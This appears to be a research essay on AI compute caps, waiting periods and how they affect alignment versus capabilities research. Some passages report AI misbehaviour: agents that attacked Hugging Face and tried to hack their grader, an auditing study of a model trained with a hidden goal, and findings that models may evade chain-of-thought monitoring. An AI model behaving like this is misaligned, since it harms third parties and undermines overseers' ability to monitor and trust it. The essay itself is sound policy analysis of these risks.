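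*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates ten research areas from 1 to 10 on several factors that affect how much AI could speed them up. A high compute rating means chips are not the main limit, so more labour would help. A high feedback rating means researchers can easily tell whether they have succeeded.

| Area | Compute | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 10.0 | 1.4 |
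| AI control (limiting harm from untrusted models) | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Interpretability | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| Supervising stronger models | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| Software that lets models act as agents | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Training and inference efficiency | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| Training after pretraining | 4.4 | 7.4 |
| Generating and selecting data | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Better pretraining algorithms | 2.1 | 7.5 |

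The first five areas, which are safety research, average 8.1 for compute, and the other five, which are capabilities research, average 4.5. If these ratings are right, a cap on experiments would slow capabilities research more than safety research, as in the earlier example that gave alignment research a labour weight of 0.7.

The ratings are weak evidence, though. They combine the judgements one person formed in about a week of thinking with answers from three chatbots. Each area also gets a single rating, and the one for interpretability fits work on small models much better than it fits a project like Gemma Scope 2. The post puts more emphasis on feedback, where capabilities research has a large advantage, and predicts that AI will speed up most capabilities research first.

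A commenter on the post suggested that the difference in compute could widen because capabilities researchers have to measure how well a model performs at the limit of its ability. Once models can do tasks that last a week, a straightforward test takes a week, unless researchers find a quicker substitute. Many alignment experiments could still use tasks that take minutes or hours.

### Trials of automated alignment researchers

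Wen and colleagues' trial used nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own work environment and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its results, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Each also received a deliberately vague starting direction so that they would not all pursue the same idea. They otherwise worked without human guidance.

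Anthropic chose the problem partly because a computer can score the outcome, which is not true of most alignment research today. The agents scored 0.97 and the human baseline was 0.23, but the agents could invent methods and worked for about 89 hours each, whereas the two researchers who provided the baseline spent less time and only tuned four existing methods.

The agents cost $18,000, slightly less than the researchers, whose seven days of work cost about $19,000 if the company spent $500,000 a year on each of them. The researchers' cost was mostly salary, but the agents' cost was for inference and training, which a cap on research compute would restrict.

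At $22 an agent-hour, the money needed to rent 48,000 H100s would pay for more than 5,000 such agents running around the clock. A company with Anthropic's resources could therefore do this kind of research on a very large scale even under a fairly tight cap, as long as the experiments stayed small.

It is less clear how much of the small-scale work carries over to larger models. Wen and colleagues' attempt at production scale showed no clear gain, but Chen and colleagues' trial in August had better results. It covered ten kinds of alignment failure, and the best methods still worked on a model 4.5 times larger than the one the agents had used. They also worked in a separate audit that tests a model's behaviour over long conversations. But the larger model was still small, so the trial doesn't show whether the methods would work on frontier models.

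If many methods fail at full scale, automation will increase the demand for large experiments. Suppose agents can find a promising method with 7,200 H100-hours ($18,000), testing it on a production model takes 100,000 H100-hours, and one method in ten passes. The last two numbers are invented. Finding one method that works then takes, on average, 72,000 H100-hours of search and a million H100-hours of testing. Agents that used less compute to search would hardly reduce the total. A cap that exempted small experiments but restricted work on production models would remove most of this programme's compute.

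Researchers would need less compute if they could better predict which methods will scale. Discarding half of the bad methods after a test on a medium-sized model would save several full-scale tests for each success. Research on how safety scales with compute would show alignment teams which small experiments they can trust, but Jensen and colleagues found little such research in 2023.

Other automated work uses compute to repeat an investigation many times. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic had an agent examine a model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden goal. A single investigation identified the goal 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, the success rate rose to 42%. This work trains no new models, so a cap on experiment compute that counted only training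 would not affect it, but a limit on internal inference would reduce the number of investigations.

### Is safety research short of compute?

Most of the projects whose compute use is known are far below frontier scale. Some people conclude that alignment research needs little compute and that a compute cap would do it little harm. Others think safety teams do small projects because they cannot get the chips for larger ones.

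These amounts of compute give some support to the first view. A cluster of 48,000 H100s could produce one of O'Brien and colleagues' models in about 20 minutes, and all of Gemma Scope in about an hour. Researchers also have good reasons to prefer small models. A team can repeat an experiment on a small model dozens of times, vary one thing at a time and release the model for others to check. Turner and colleagues set out to make their test models smaller for similar reasons, and would probably have done so even with unlimited chips.

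Published projects are a biased sample, however, because researchers usually don't propose a large experiment if they expect to be refused the compute, and experiments that never run aren't published. OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly had requests for compute turned down. The shortage is easier to see outside the companies, because universities and non-profits have far fewer chips than frontier developers. The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025, offers cloud computing alongside its grants.

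Anthropic's own figure is another reason to doubt that safety work at frontier companies uses little compute. Eight million H100-hours a week is enough to train about 500 models like O'Brien and colleagues' every week. No company publishes nearly that many small projects, so most of the 6% probably goes to something larger, such as experiments on production models or extensive testing of new ones. Some of it may be work that an outsider would not call alignment research. In either case, a compute cap could take away far more compute than the published papers account for.

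A team that uses a lot of compute is not necessarily short of it, since it may use whatever it has and gain little from the last tenth. Gan assumes diminishing returns of this kind. In that model, doubling safety's share of compute from 5% to 10% raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth, partly because half of the learning comes from other sources, such as studying models already in use.

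A compute shortage could still develop as AI systems take over more of the labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion, because labour and compute each limit how useful the other is. The evaluation group METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent research speed-up to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half when the growth in research compute that AI encouraged is counted separately.

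Tadepalli illustrates the argument with a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives labour an exponent of 0.55 and research compute one of 0.45. If AI multiplied labour by four and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 2.1 times as fast. If compute also quadrupled, progress would be four times as fast. Alignment research may depend more on labour. With exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, the same increase in labour alone would make it three times as fast. A safety team with constant compute would then lose less, but it would still miss about a third of the possible gain.

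A constant share of a growing total would offset this. If total compute doubles every six months and safety research keeps its 6%, safety teams would become shorter of compute only if AI more than doubled their effective labour every six months. If a cap stopped research compute from growing, the compute in that 6% share would stop growing too, while the number of capable AI researchers kept rising.

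### Limits that more compute would not remove

Compute may matter less than either side of this dispute supposes. The ICML position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to alignment research, and that useful progress depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects the assumption that alignment research will speed up as AI systems improve, an assumption that has led some forecasters to expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

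The paper's claim is about intelligence, which is a separate input from compute. A very able AI researcher with no chips for experiments would also be limited by something other than intelligence. So the paper's conclusion is compatible with a shortage of compute, and a company's unwillingness to give its safety teams chips could itself count as an institutional failure.

Extra chips will do little for an organisation that is not ready to use the research. Suppose a safety team has the people to check 20 results a week and its agents already produce 30. Doubling the agents' compute might raise output to perhaps 60, but the team could still rely on only 20. It would gain more from spending on reviewers, better automatic checks or a way to apply finished results when training the next model. If the team could tell in advance which experiments to drop, it would lose nothing from a cap that cut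 its agents' output from 30 results to 20.

The trials with agents show that this problem is smaller for some kinds of work. When a computer can score the outcome, nine agents can make 800 hours of progress with hardly any review. Someone still has to decide whether the score measures the right thing and arrange the test on a production model. Theory has the lowest feedback rating in the table, and checking it may take nearly as much expert time as the original work, unless the result is a proof that software can verify.

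If institutional capacity takes years to build, a company that saves its safety compute for the 6 to 12 months when AI researchers are at their best will have many chips and agents but no tested way of using their results. A smaller amount of compute now, enough to run automated projects from the first idea to a change in a production model, would then be more useful than a larger amount later. A company could reasonably wait if the view that the paper criticises were correct.

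A company could find out whether chips or review capacity limits its safety research by comparing how long safety experiments wait for chips with how long finished results wait for someone to check them. If the wait for chips is longer, a cap on all research compute would slow its safety work, and setting compute aside for safety would speed it up. If the wait for review is longer, neither policy would have much effect until the company could review more results. No frontier company appears to have published either figure.

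## Whether slowing both kinds of research makes AI safer

A compute cap could make AI safer even if it slows safety research as much as capabilities research. The argument for this assumes that what matters is how much safety work gets done before anyone builds AI with dangerous capabilities, not when that happens. A cap delays those capabilities, which gives safety work more time. Some of that work depends on people and institutions rather than chips, so it continues at its usual speed under a cap.

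### The calendar-time argument

A short formula expresses the argument:

S = s_a·T + s_h·T/k

S is the total safety work done before AI reaches the dangerous threshold, and T is the number of years AI would take to reach it without a cap. The cap slows both kinds of AI-run research to a fraction k of their normal speed. AI systems would produce s_a units of safety work a year at full speed, and people and institutions produce s_h.

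The cap lengthens the time to the threshold from T to T/k. Automated researchers work at k times their normal speed for 1/k times as long, so they produce s_a·T in total with or without the cap. Human researchers work at full speed for the whole longer period, so they produce more in total.

Suppose that AI systems produce 8 units of safety work a year, people produce 2, and the threshold is one year away. Without a cap, they produce 10 units in total before the threshold. A cap that halves the speed of both capabilities research and automated safety research moves the threshold to two years away. AI systems still produce 8 units in that time, but people produce 4 instead of 2, which raises the total to 12.

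The gain therefore depends on how much safety work the cap does not slow. If people and AI researchers each produced 5 units a year, the same cap would raise the total to 15. If AI did all the safety work, the total would stay at 10 and the cap would only postpone the danger. Any speed-up from automation has the opposite effect. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, the threshold would be six months away, people would produce only 1 unit, and the total would fall to 9.

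Calendar-time work includes reading and checking results, passing laws, training outside evaluators and securing data centres. The formula may understate its value, because it treats human and AI work as interchangeable. For example, the team in the previous section could check 20 results a week while its agents produced 30, so in a year without a cap it could rely on 1,040 results. At half speed, the agents would produce 15 a week for two years, and the team could check all 1,560.

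Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, makes the broader claim that the amount of time matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment work. In the formula, this is true only if restraint slows those systems by a smaller factor than it lengthens the time available, since more time at a proportionally lower speed adds no alignment work. Carlsmith wants restraint to work this way, and regards making room for alignment research, including automated alignment research, as the key goal of holding capabilities back.

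The two kinds of research may slow by different amounts. If safety research runs at a fraction k_s of its normal speed and capabilities research runs at a fraction k_c, the formula becomes S = (s_a·k_s + s_h)·T/k_c. The table uses the same invented outputs as before.

| Case | Speed of AI-run safety research | Speed of capabilities research | Years to threshold | Total safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
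| No cap | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Both slow by half | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| Safety research exempt | 100% | 50% | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Company cuts safety first | 20% | 41% | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Capabilities slow by less | 50% | 75% | 1.3 | 8.0 |

An exemption for safety research adds far more safety work than the extra human time does. The fourth case uses the earlier example in which managers kept 29 of their 30 units for capabilities research, and assumes that speed is proportional to compute. In that case, total safety work falls even though the threshold is more than twice as far away. The last case could arise if a company still gained capabilities from sources that the cap doesn't limit, such as algorithms that other people publish.

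If a cap halves the speed of capabilities research, the total stays at 10 or more as long as AI-run safety research keeps at least 37.5% of its normal speed. The argument therefore still holds after some cuts to safety research, but not after the kind that competition might encourage.

### What researchers could do with the time

The formula gives a month of safety work the same value whenever it happens. But if the most useful alignment work needs AI that nobody has built yet, a delay now might gain little. Dario Amodei thinks this was a good objection when people proposed a pause in 2023. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

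Amodei thinks current models have changed this because researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. The essay describes the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A group of agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. Amodei believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models became that dangerous, and they spent it on alignment.

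The incident is good evidence that current models have faults worth studying, but weaker evidence that solutions found on these models will work on much stronger ones. The trials of automated researchers did not settle that question. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that a year or two would not be enough to learn with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. The group thinks that making the risk very small will take many years. On that view, a year could still do a lot of good, since reducing a large risk takes less time than removing nearly all of it.

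Even if only future AI can do the most useful work, a cap that is still in force when that AI arrives can lengthen the time researchers have to use it before the dangerous threshold. Suppose that AI becomes good enough for this work four-fifths of the way to the threshold. Researchers would then have it for about ten weeks on the one-year schedule and about twenty at half speed. The AI would do the same amount of work in either case, but people would have twice as long to decide which results to trust.

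A cap delays every model, so on any given date safety researchers would also have weaker models to study and to use as assistants. But they would have longer with each model before a more dangerous one replaced it. If the cap delays reaching the dangerous threshold by the same proportion, they lose nothing by working with weaker models for a while. They do lose if someone outside the cap, such as a rival that doesn't slow down, determines when the danger arrives.

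### Waiting periods

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) proposes five principles for a law on frontier AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing. The limit on self-improvement would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

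For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days, rather than the recommended 60 to 90, to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time.

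Safety researchers can use the new model during those 14 days. The commitment, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), rules out only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The proposed law has a similar restriction. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) also reports that safety and security work can continue with the model. For two weeks, Anthropic's safety teams could therefore have a model that is better at AI research than the one its capabilities teams use.

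A stricter design would let researchers study the new model but not use it for other work. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a set number of days. The period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. An alignment team could examine the new model for hidden goals, but could not have it write code for an unrelated alignment experiment. This rule avoids arguments about whether a project counts as safety research, but automated alignment research would have to rely on older models. In the earlier calculation, a waiting period without an exemption slowed alignment research more than capabilities research, because alignment research depended more on labour.

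Both versions need a definition of a new model. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid the wait by upgrading its research model in many small steps. annawang's rule would prevent this by comparing each version with the last model to complete its wait, not with the version just before it.

### How much delay a waiting period would bring

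The AI Futures Project welcomed the idea, but estimates that it would gain much less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland gives these median delays from the group's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

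The estimates for the longer period generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. A rule that did not cover smaller upgrades would gain less time. Lifland stresses that both estimates are very uncertain.

Gould and Bostock (2026) ran a similar calculation for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. In their calculation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. These results are close to Lifland's for the automation of white-collar work, but both calculations used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

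Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is small because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The company loses only the difference between the two models' work. This difference matters more when models are improving quickly and do most of the research, which may be why the later milestones are delayed more.

Each day of waiting delayed superintelligence by about 2.6 days in the 14-day case and 2.1 days in the 60-day case. If the lower ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of almost six months. The required wait could be longer, since the ratio was lower in the 60-day case than in the 14-day case. The nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested earlier would fit Amodei's stated aim better than 60 to 90 days.

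Häggström calculates that the 14-day commitment would gain 84 days in total, assuming that six generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI and that research stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock's 37 days is a better estimate of the effect on research, which won't stop for two weeks each time. Häggström objects that a company that believes it may be on course for catastrophe has better options than a delay of under three months, including giving up the project. This objection applies to both estimates.

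Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. That is probably a slight underestimate. The postponement may improve safety more than it slows capabilities. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and according to Parekh is now moving more than 100 others. In the formula, this raises s_h directly, even if the threshold doesn't move.

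### Waiting periods compared with compute caps

A model from two or three months earlier is often nearly as good as the newest one, so a short waiting period leaves a company with most of its research capacity. A tight compute cap removes much of that capacity however good the models are, which helps explain why Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15% cap on capabilities research would cause a delay of about a year.

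The AI Futures Project supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, and it is more hopeful about caps on research compute than Amodei is. Amodei's fifth principle would instead stop companies from training or deploying models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland thinks compute caps are the more promising way to slow development now, because a threshold rule depends on judging whether a model is safe enough, and Lifland expects disputes over that given the state of the science.

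A waiting period doesn't take chips away from safety research. If safety teams are exempt from the wait, they can continue their experiments and also use the newest model. If a 60–90 day wait with this exemption moved the threshold back by two months in the one-year example, total safety work would rise from 10 to about 11.7 units. A general cap that slowed all research and doubled the time to the threshold, to two years, would add only slightly more, raising the total to 12 units.

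However, most of the extra work from the exempt waiting period would come from AI researchers, while all of the extra work from the general cap would come from people and institutions. A government that needs a year to set up an inspection agency would get little from two extra months, however much alignment research AI systems completed in that time. Without an exemption, the same two-month delay would raise the total to only about 10.3, even if it slowed AI-run safety research by no more than capabilities research.

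Policymakers could also combine a compute cap with a waiting period. The cap would limit the amount of capabilities research, and the waiting period would stop a company from immediately making up the difference with a better model. For now, the 14-day trial mostly gives companies practice at keeping a finished model out of some of their own research. Lifland counts this as one of the trial's benefits, since companies will need to know how to do it under any longer rule.

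### Rivals that keep going

If one company or country slows down, a rival may reach the dangerous threshold first. In the one-year example, a cap at half speed delays the threshold from one year to two. An uncapped rival that is six months behind would reach it in a year and a half. By then, AI researchers at the capped companies would have produced 6 units of safety work and human researchers 3. The total of 9 is less than the 10 they would have produced with no cap.

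The result depends heavily on the size of the lead. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. With a twelve-month lead, the total would be the full 12 units. If one company slowed alone with a rival three months behind, the total would be 7.5 units. If AI-run safety research were exempt and continued at full speed, even the lone company's total would reach 12.5 units before its rival caught up.

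These totals may be too generous, because the rival might not use the safety work. In that case, slowing down helps only if other companies adopt the methods or the work protects against a rival's system in some other way. But a rival that advances mainly by copying the leader would slow down when the leader did, and the threshold would move back further than the example assumes.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the US compute advantage over China, which Parrack puts at about nine to one, matters more than the size of the US research lead. As AI takes over research, more chips mean more AI researchers and more experiments. One leading US company may have about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast with equally capable models. The company could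 therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety, then match China's pace with about 29% of its own compute, if research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures imply.

The argument is stronger for a cap combined with more safety research than for a cap alone. Parrack wants the US to keep research spending at or above China's and put some of the remaining compute into safety and security. The nine-to-one figure compares national totals. If China pooled its chips and the US divided its own equally among four companies, each US company would have only 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project and, by the same square-root rule, would do research 1.5 times as fast. Parrack considers this possibility, along with the failure of US export controls on chips.

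A company could lose its research lead to theft even if it didn't slow down. Frontier companies are not on course to protect their models and algorithms from a hostile state, and Parrack thinks slower development would give them time to improve their security. Amodei says Anthropic used some of the time from its postponed training run to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Parrack also doubts that a company would lose much overall by slowing down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier company might avoid some of these delays.

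*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is far more critical of Anthropic's strategy but agrees with Amodei that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. The AI Futures Project would instead pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the group would resume development, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because powerful AI has large benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first.

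Some of this disagreement is about whether rivals would respond to restraint. Carlsmith gives an example in which each side wants to go slowly if it expects the other to. Suppose that racing brings a 50% chance of human extinction if your country wins and 60% if the other does, but that the chance is only 10% if both go slowly. If the other side races, you have a reason to race too. If it goes slowly, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning might well not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. People often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, assuming that China will never slow down could make it less likely to. Carlsmith grants that a government that didn't believe in the risk might race regardless.

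A company can also make its restraint conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which a company stops capabilities research, moves staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its rivals don't follow. This limits how much of its lead the company risks. Irving thinks this would be difficult in practice because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

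International restraint would probably weaken over time even if governments agreed to it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly under a serious agreement, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, though automated research could speed up progress. Carlsmith therefore doubts that a pause could hold for decades, but not that it could hold for a few years, and the early years would be the most valuable for alignment research anyway.

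### When the limit ends

A company's research may speed up sharply after a cap ends. Suppose the half-speed cap in the one-year example ends after a year, when capabilities are halfway to the threshold. If research returns to normal speed, capabilities reach the threshold six months later, and total safety work is 11 units. If research runs at double speed because the company has stockpiled chips and ideas, they reach it in three months, and the total is 10.5 units.

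The cap still helps a little in that second case, but only because safety research speeds up too. If capabilities research ran at twice its normal speed and AI-run safety research only returned to normal, the total would be 8.5, and the cap would do harm. The totals may also understate the harm of fast progress close to the threshold, since people would have the least time to react when mistakes were most dangerous.

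A fixed limit on research makes a sudden jump more likely when a company is growing. If the imaginary company's compute grew fourfold under a 30-unit limit and the limit then ended, the company could go back to using 75% of its compute for research. That would raise research from 30 units to 300 almost at once. A regulator could prevent this by raising the limit in stages, and could require safety research to grow first.

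If training is delayed, algorithmic improvements can accumulate unused, as chips can, and then be applied all at once. For this reason, annawang would delay the use of each new version inside the company rather than training itself. Training would continue, so fewer unused improvements would accumulate.

Carlsmith thinks restraint should consist of rules that continue to apply at each new level of capability, with a realistic way for a company to show that it is ready for the next one, rather than a single pause followed by a renewed race. Under such a system, the accumulated progress would not all be released on one date. However, someone would have to judge safety at every step, and a compute cap avoids the need for that kind of judgement.

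### What a delay costs

Delay also postpones the benefits of safe AI. People keep dying of diseases that advanced AI might cure, and other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, remain. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, if we count only the interests of people alive today, even a perfectly run slowdown should last a few years at most.

Carlsmith compares these costs with the benefits in rough numbers. About 0.75% of people die each year, and a 10% risk of a catastrophe unrelated to AI over a century comes to about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future generations. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve that reduction in each year of delay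 for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

By this standard, the general cap in the one-year example would justify its extra year if the 2 additional units of human work lowered the risk by about one percentage point, or by much less if future generations count heavily. That seems easy enough to achieve if the starting risk is large and some of the work is as basic as checking results that nobody has had time to read. It would be harder if the risk were already 1%, which is why Carlsmith criticises advocates who would demand near-certainty of safety before lifting any restraint.

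The comparison leaves out the side effects of enforcing a slowdown. Carlsmith worries most about international arrangements that concentrate power, for example by merging AI development into one project or by relying on one country's military dominance. Democracies could also lose their lead over authoritarian states if they show restraint. A cap that a government applies to companies within its borders raises less concern about concentrated power, because the regulator can limit their research without controlling any AI itself.

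## Telling safety compute from capabilities compute

A regulator must decide which work counts as safety research before exempting it from a cap or reserving compute for it. In the one-year example, exempting safety research raised total safety work from 12 units to 20. A company would lose much of that gain if auditors wrongly counted its safety work as capabilities research, and the cap would achieve little if the company could pass off capabilities research as safety research.

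Waiting periods need a similar boundary. In the proposal that Lifland quotes, Amodei notes that companies have for years used models for mundane jobs, such as making their chips' calculations more efficient and writing code to filter data. Someone would have to decide whether a new model may do those jobs during the wait, and whether it may help stop its successor from cheating on tests, since that would make the successor a better programmer as well as more honest.

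### Why the boundary is hard to draw

Much safety work also makes models more useful. For example, alignment researchers worry about coding agents that fake their test results, and customers don't want to pay for such agents. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator will struggle to separate them because companies know far more about their own projects than the regulator does.

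Daniel Tan, in *Labs' unpublishable alignment science* (2026), suspects that companies hold alignment results they can never publish because the results reveal too much about capabilities secrets, such as their post-training methods. Post-training is the stage after pretraining in which developers shape how a model behaves. Tan is guessing from outside the companies, but the guess is plausible because developers use post-training to make models both better behaved and better at their tasks.

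An auditor could classify a project by its purpose or by its effects. Purpose is easy to ask about, but the answer comes from the company being audited. Effects are closer to what a cap is meant to limit, but researchers often don't know what an experiment will lead to, and any gain in capabilities may appear a year later in another team's model.

### A definition that errs towards capabilities

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition of the work that a cap would limit. Under their requirements, restricting compute for these activities must slow AI progress substantially, even when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the limit. The definition must also be simple enough that reasonable experts would mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much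 it helps capabilities.

Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and lets people outside the companies keep using the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. Their definition therefore excludes external access, "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development" from the capabilities total. If auditors found the boundary too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider counting one or both of the narrow categories as capabilities.

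They don't expect the definition to identify exactly which work improves capabilities, but they would much rather it count harmless work as capabilities work than let work that speeds up AI escape the cap. A safety project that could plausibly lead to better models would therefore probably count as capabilities work.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Wen and colleagues' whole search for ways to supervise a stronger model cost about as much as 7,200 H100-hours, which is less than 0.1% of the rough estimate of Anthropic's weekly safety compute. Misclassifying a project of that size wouldn't noticeably change the company's total. But automated research can consist of thousands of small projects, so auditors would have to add up similar ones before deciding whether to ignore them.

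The preference for overcounting hurts alignment research. Under a strict definition, a cap on capabilities research also limits dual-use alignment work, which improves both safety and capabilities. Suppose 3 of the imaginary company's 5 units of safety compute go to dual-use work, and a rule caps capabilities research at 30 units. The auditor counts 73 units against the cap instead of 70. If managers cut all of that work by the same proportion to meet the cap, dual-use work falls from 3 units to about 1.2, and safety research as a whole loses about a third of its compute, even though the rule is meant to exempt it.

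A strict definition need not reduce the total amount of safety research, because the company could put some of the 43 units it frees into narrow safety activities. But the definition would change the mix of research, because managers would have a reason to favour looking for hidden goals in finished models over finding better ways to train them, regardless of which did more for safety.

Whether the strict definition is better depends on how much capabilities research a looser one would let through. Suppose that in the one-year example the speed of each kind of AI-run research rises with the square root of its compute. With a loose definition and honest companies, the 30-unit cap leads to about 15.3 units of safety work before the threshold, compared with about 13.2 under the strict definition with proportional cuts. The loose definition loses this advantage once the company disguises about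 10 units of capabilities compute as safety compute.

Ten units is twice the company's original safety programme, so an auditor might well notice. It is also only a seventh of the original capabilities programme, and a company in a close race would be tempted to hide that much. Westover and Sheffield's preference is therefore easiest to defend when audits are weak. A regulator with good auditors could use a looser definition and lose less alignment research.

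A strict definition of safety compute does less harm under an earmark than under a cap. Dual-use work doesn't count towards an earmark's minimum for safety, but the company can continue it without penalty. Under a cap, the same work uses up part of the company's allowance.

### Hard cases

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop the method to teach models goals that nobody can write down as a formula, and it became central to making chatbots useful. In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Under a strict definition of safety compute, such training would almost certainly count as capabilities research. A study that only measured whether the method teaches models to flatter users might count as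 a narrow safety activity. Correcting the flattery would be harder to exempt, because a model that tells users when they are wrong is a better adviser.

Methods for supervising stronger models are even harder to separate from capabilities research, because researchers, including Wen and colleagues, often judge these methods by how capable the stronger model becomes. A company that lacks correct answers to hard scientific questions could use the same method to train a model that is better at science. An auditor following Westover and Sheffield's preference would probably count the work as capabilities research. Yet people may need these methods to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so a strict definition of safety compute could be especially harmful here.

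Interpretability tools can also advance capabilities, even though interpretability research seems easier to exempt because explaining a model doesn't improve it. Suppose a team builds a tool that finds the training examples responsible for a fault. Another team could use it to find the examples from which models learn skills fastest, and so train new models with less compute. Nobody could have been sure of this when the first team ran its experiments. An auditor could count those experiments as safety research and every later run that uses the tool to improve training as capabilities research. This would be fair to the first team, but it would let a company count some of its exploratory capabilities work as safety research.

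OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes a safety study with a similar problem. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before answering, which people and other models can check for signs of misbehaviour. The researchers studied how well models reason without writing anything out, and how far models can control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing after some changes to their architecture, and when the base model was better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they wrote. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor by their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

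Companies need to know this before they rely on such monitoring. But knowing which architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning could also help someone build a more capable model. Studies that vary pretraining can also need a lot of compute, so an auditor couldn't always treat them as too small to count.

A general-purpose research agent's compute is hard to classify because the same model may improve a training algorithm and test a safety method on the same day. Training the agent is capabilities research, since a better agent speeds up both kinds of work. An auditor could classify the compute used to run the agent task by task. Larsen and Dean propose that companies record which research jobs an agent starts, so that the auditor can assign the agent's own compute to the projects it served.

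Safety compute is harder to tell from capabilities compute when one session serves both purposes. Suppose an agent spends nine hours on an alignment experiment and one hour speeding up training code that the whole company uses. If any capabilities benefit makes a job count as capabilities research, an auditor who treats the session as a single job must count all ten hours. If the log separates the tasks, the auditor counts only one hour. Companies would then have a reason to keep their agents' tasks separate, which would also make the records easier to check.

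### Counting any capabilities benefit

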